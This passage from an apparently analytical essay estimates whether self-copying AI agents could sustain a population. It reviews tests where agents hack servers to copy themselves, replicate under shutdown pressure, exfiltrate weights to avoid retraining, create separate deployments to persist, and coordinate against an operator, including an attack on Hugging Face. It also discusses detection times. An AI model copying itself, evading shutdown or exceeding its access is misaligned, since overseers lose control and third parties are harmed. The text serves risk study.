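The last column differs so much because the model refused in 62% of runs in the first round, in none in the second and in 78% in the third. Refusals depended partly on how the prompt described the task, and copies inherit their parent's prompt. Leaving refusals out makes sense when measuring what the model can do, but a population count has to include them because a copy that refuses to copy itself leaves no successors.

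Faulty copying could explain the falling success rate, but the experiment can't show whether it does, because each round used a different server with a different weakness. The copies were also better at breaking in than the original, gaining full control of the server in 94% and 96% of runs, against 64% for the original. Once in control, however, the later generations installed a working copy only 9% and 7% of the time, against 30% for the original. Air and colleagues attribute most first-round failures at this stage to file transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Both are faults in the set-up, which a copy could inherit.

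In those rounds the researchers' software restarted each copy. In another version, the agent that built the copy also had to launch it on its next task, and 3 of 48 runs did so. Air and colleagues also ran one chain with no restarts. They started Qwen3.6-27B once on a rented machine in Canada, and it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. They report no success rate for such chains. At the one-in-three rate of the single-copy tests, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time.

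Each unit in the chain had exactly one target, so R could not have exceeded 1 however well the agents performed. The chain shows that w is above zero and that a lineage can reach a third generation of copies.

Copying took between 30 and 60 minutes, and about 54 minutes per copy in the chain. This is the best measurement of the set-up delay so far. A delay this short would hardly matter, because with a death rate of one in three per day, an hour's delay lowers R by about 1.4%. Earning money or finding the next machine could take far longer, and no test included either.

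If failed attempts also take an hour, an agent with the 6% success rate of the third round would make a copy every 16 hours, or about 1.5 a day. That is three times the rate of 0.5 per day used in the earlier examples, but it assumes a steady supply of servers that are easy to break into and have GPUs able to run the model. The smaller Qwen models ran on a single data-centre GPU in these tests, and Air and colleagues say they would also fit on a high-end consumer card, but few internet-facing servers have a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that have suitable GPUs and that current models can break into. They didn't test this, so a remains unknown.

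### Populations on closed networks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which a copy of a worm can have several successors. Each copy starts an independent agent that looks for more machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of fifteen seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Its lineages reached as many as seven generations.

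Growing from one unit to about 21 in a week implies an average doubling time of roughly 1.6 days. The doubling time was probably shorter at first, since the easiest machines run out. This estimate is the closest anyone has come to measuring λ − μ for AI agents. To stop a population growing at that rate, defenders would have to find each unit within about 2.3 days on average.

The average number of copies made per unit wouldn't give R here. One founder and 20 copies make 21 units, so the average is 20/21, just below 1. Any family tree that starts with one founder and stops growing gives a similar figure, whatever its true R. An estimate of R would have to come from the first few generations, while free machines are still plentiful.

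The researchers built the network to be vulnerable and didn't try to make the worm hard to detect, so the runs can't show how long copies would last against defenders. The 20 copies may also not be fully independent, because a captured machine with a GPU could run the model for copies on machines without one. Cleaning that one machine could then stop several agents.

In October 2026, Anthropic tested whether a replicator could run without data-centre GPUs. In Zhou and Freeman (2026), *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură*, citing Reuters, reports that the company also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each.

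A unit spread over 15 boxes has more points of failure than a unit on one server. Suppose each box has a 1% chance per day of going offline, perhaps because its owner unplugs it, and losing any box stops the model. The unit then has a 14% chance per day of stopping. It would need spare boxes, or a way to replace lost ones, to last much more than a week on average.

In a separate test on a simulated network, one model directed the spread of another and reached all eight available machines in four runs out of five. With so few runs, a true success rate anywhere from about 38% to 96% would fit the result. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) collects objections from critics who argue that the test didn't show self-replication because the model in control ran somewhere else. This objection affects how to count the population. If the eight copies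 could do nothing without the outside model, the population stayed at one unit, but if they could have taken over its job, the population grew to nine.

Zhou and Freeman write that a replicator on such devices might have a doubling time of days, though they don't base this on a measured growth rate. They expect models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the smaller models keep improving at their past rate. GLM-5.2 was the weakest model that completed the whole sequence in the simplified tests.

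Outside experts disagreed about how much weight to give the tests. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the paper interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the prospect of a worm that improvises. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario worth considering but said nobody yet knows how likely it is. Ji's position seems right on the evidence so far, since none of these tests estimates how often copies would stop running.

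### Would an agent try?

The number of attempts a unit makes per day also depends on whether it tries to copy itself at all. Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents would do so without being told to. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines managed as one system, and could add instances of itself with a single command. Its task was to keep response times low as requests increased. Each model had ten trials.

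Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72b both added instances in every trial. Claude always added two, never more than the task required, while Qwen added an average of 6.6 and always exceeded the requirement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents they tested have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication under pressure.

"Self-replication" is a strong word for this behaviour, because adding instances is the normal way to handle extra requests, and a cautious human operator might also add too many. The averages of 2 and 6.6 can't be treated as reproduction numbers, because the researchers didn't test whether an added instance would start others, and the cluster supplied the machines. The trials do show that models with the same success rate can differ threefold in how many copies they make when copying is easy.

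The team then forbade the agents to use extra resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adding instances, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from adding them in 90% of trials to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4 still added them in every trial. When the instructions threatened shutdown, o4-mini added instances in 30% of trials. With ten trials per setting, that difference is a single trial, so it's weak evidence that the threat made the model more likely to copy itself.

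*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds a scenario in which an automated process repeatedly removes instances from the agent's deployment, the set of instances that the cluster manages together. The agent is instructed to keep its service available. Any instances it adds to the same deployment are exposed to the same process, so it has to create a separate deployment to persist.

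Averaged over 21 model versions, the agents started at least one new instance in 62% of trials but created a separate deployment in only 12%. Fourteen of the 21 never created one. Some kept adding instances to the shrinking deployment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a separate deployment most often, in 70% of trials, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 40%.

This is the only one of these experiments that tests whether agents place copies where one event won't remove them all. Instances in a single deployment act as one cell, and most agents made more units without founding a second cell. The evidence for this is stronger for the group of models than for any one model. If each model had ten trials here too, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%, and the scores of 70% and 40% could come from equally capable models. All 21 versions date from 2025 or earlier,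 and newer models may well do better, given how much Claude improved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the tests by Air and colleagues.

Other evidence on whether agents would try to replicate is mixed. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which Claude 3 Opus took the opportunity to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, after training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the control condition was 0.5%. The UK's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although models' success on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. A population started on purpose wouldn't need agents that replicate spontaneously, since its founders would be instructed to copy themselves.

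### How long would copies last?

Estimates of the death rate are much weaker. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most careful study of whether unauthorised agents would survive. METR examined the most capable agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked whether they could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

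This judgement is based on tests and confidential information and does not include a rate. METR also acknowledges that it let companies redact material, and that any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information.

One participant in a related exercise gave an estimate close to a death rate. Anthropic let a red-teamer, a tester who plays the attacker, work inside the company and look for ways a misaligned Claude could start such a deployment. He thought that an agent taking enough actions to achieve anything meaningful would be caught within a few days, or weeks at most, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). If that means an average life of between three days and three weeks, the death rate is between about 0.33 and 0.05 per day. This is one expert's guess about one company. It also describes a correlated failure, because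 he expected the company, once it caught the agent, to find and undo most of what the agent had done.

80,000 Hours also describes a test of whether an agent can earn money. Income limits both how long a unit lasts and how many copies it can fund. Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000, with instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. A model that earns something in one run out of four on average would still have a 32% chance of failing all four, so the test can't rule out occasional success. But a rogue agent has to cover its costs routinely. At Segerie's figure of a dollar an hour, $5,000 would keep one unit without income running for about 200 days, or several units for a much shorter time.

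The OpenAI agents that shared a message board are the largest group of AI agents to act together against its operator's intentions, and the group grew by recruitment. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a set of experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but one set up the board that evening. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), more than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had used it, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

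The board's membership grew through recruitment rather than copying, although a chart of it would look like population growth. All 1,200 agents came from OpenAI's own experiments, and many joined when the company launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. Recruitment can be very fast because a recruit needs no new machine, weights or money. Here it was limited by the number of agents OpenAI chose to launch, and nothing replaced those agents once their runs ended.

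The episode's end is a rare real example of correlated failure. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of two batches stopped at the same point, though they had started at different times. METR doesn't know why. Activity on the board had fallen sharply by the end of the next day. A death rate calculated from the preceding days would not have predicted the drop. METR's figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the investigators relied on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

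No published study appears to have measured a death rate for AI agents outside a laboratory, partly because nobody can responsibly release a self-copying agent to find out how long it lasts. Uuk and colleagues similarly write that realistic evidence may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties. Companies could record how long agents run in ordinary use, but those runs end mostly because somebody has finished with the agent.

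The nearest substitutes for data on how long AI agents survive come from other intruders. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, which found that organisations took a median of 10 days to detect a break-in. If detection came at a constant rate and always led to removal, the average intruder would last about 14 days, giving a death rate of 0.07 per day. However, an agent that fills a GPU is harder to overlook than a human intruder quietly stealing data. The figure also leaves out intruders who were never found.

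In an escaped population, R is above 1 if each unit makes more than μ/(p × w) attempts per day. If we take the 6% from the last round of tests by Air and colleagues as a rough value for p × w, a unit that lasts 14 days on average has to find and attack about one suitable machine a day, and a unit that lasts three days has to find and attack five or six. No one has measured how many a unit could find.

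### Why a time horizon is not a lifetime

METR also publishes a better-known measure of agents' reliability, the time horizon. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes it as how long a skilled person takes to do the software and research tasks that an agent completes in half of its attempts. In a 2026 update, the best model measured had a time horizon of about five hours, and the horizon was doubling about every four months.

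It would be convenient to treat the horizon as a half-life and get μ from it. METR originally estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If agents failed at a constant rate, with an even chance of failing within 289 minutes, the chance of getting through t minutes would be

0.5^(t/289)

The rate would be about 0.14 per hour, or 3.5 per day, and the average unit would last just under seven hours. With a copying rate of 0.5 per day, R would be about 0.14, and any population of such agents would quickly die out.

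METR's figures are inconsistent with a constant failure rate. According to the formula, the agent should complete 93-minute tasks 80% of the time, but METR estimated the 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Matching that estimate would require a half-life of about 84 minutes, less than a third of the 289 minutes used in the formula. Agents fail short tasks more often than they would at a constant rate, and long tasks less often.

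Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length could produce this pattern. Suppose a model always succeeds at half of the five-hour tasks and always fails at the other half. Its 50% horizon is five hours, but that does not mean it tends to fail after five hours of work. The agent could go on copying itself indefinitely if every step of copying were a task it always completes, but it would never make a copy if even one step were a task it always fails.

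The minutes also measure how long a person would need for a task, and an agent may take much less time or much more. Failing a task doesn't necessarily end an agent, and an agent that completes every task can still be found and shut down.

The time horizon doesn't predict success at copying either. Even if the job that Air and colleagues set would take a skilled person four hours, the constant-rate formula gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 56% chance of success. It succeeded in 16% of runs, though the job is very different from METR's tasks.

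### The parameters one by one

The table lists the best available evidence for each quantity. Test conditions are often more favourable to the agents than the outside world, so the measured values of p and w are better read as what is possible than as averages.

| Parameter | Best evidence | Conditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt leaves a running copy (p) | 19% for Qwen3.5-122B and 33% for Qwen3.6-27B, refusals excluded (Air and colleagues) | One server at a known address, one planted weakness, no other defences | Success against defended servers |
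| Share of copies that can copy again (w) | Copies made further copies in 9% and 6% of runs; one unaided chain of three (Air and colleagues). Up to seven generations on a closed network (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*) | Researchers restarted copies that already worked, or made the network vulnerable | How many copies can't copy, and whether ability declines over long lineages |
| Time to make a copy | 30 to 60 minutes (Air and colleagues) | Target and computing power supplied | Time to find or pay for the next machine |
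| Attempts per day (a) | None outside tests that supplied the targets | Not applicable | How many suitable machines an agent can find, and how often it would try |
| Growth rate (λ − μ) | One unit to about 21 in a week (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*) | 33 machines, deliberately vulnerable, worm not built to hide | Growth where suitable machines are scarce and owners respond |
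| Income | $0 in four runs (80,000 Hours) | Four days, $5,000, Claude Opus 4.7 | Longer periods and newer models |
| Death rate (μ) | A red-teamer's guess of days or weeks before detection (80,000 Hours) | One company's internal systems | Any measurement for AI agents outside a laboratory |
| Correlated failure | Many agents stopped at the same point on 12 July 2026 (METR) | One company's experiments, cause unknown | What share of losses would hit many copies at once |
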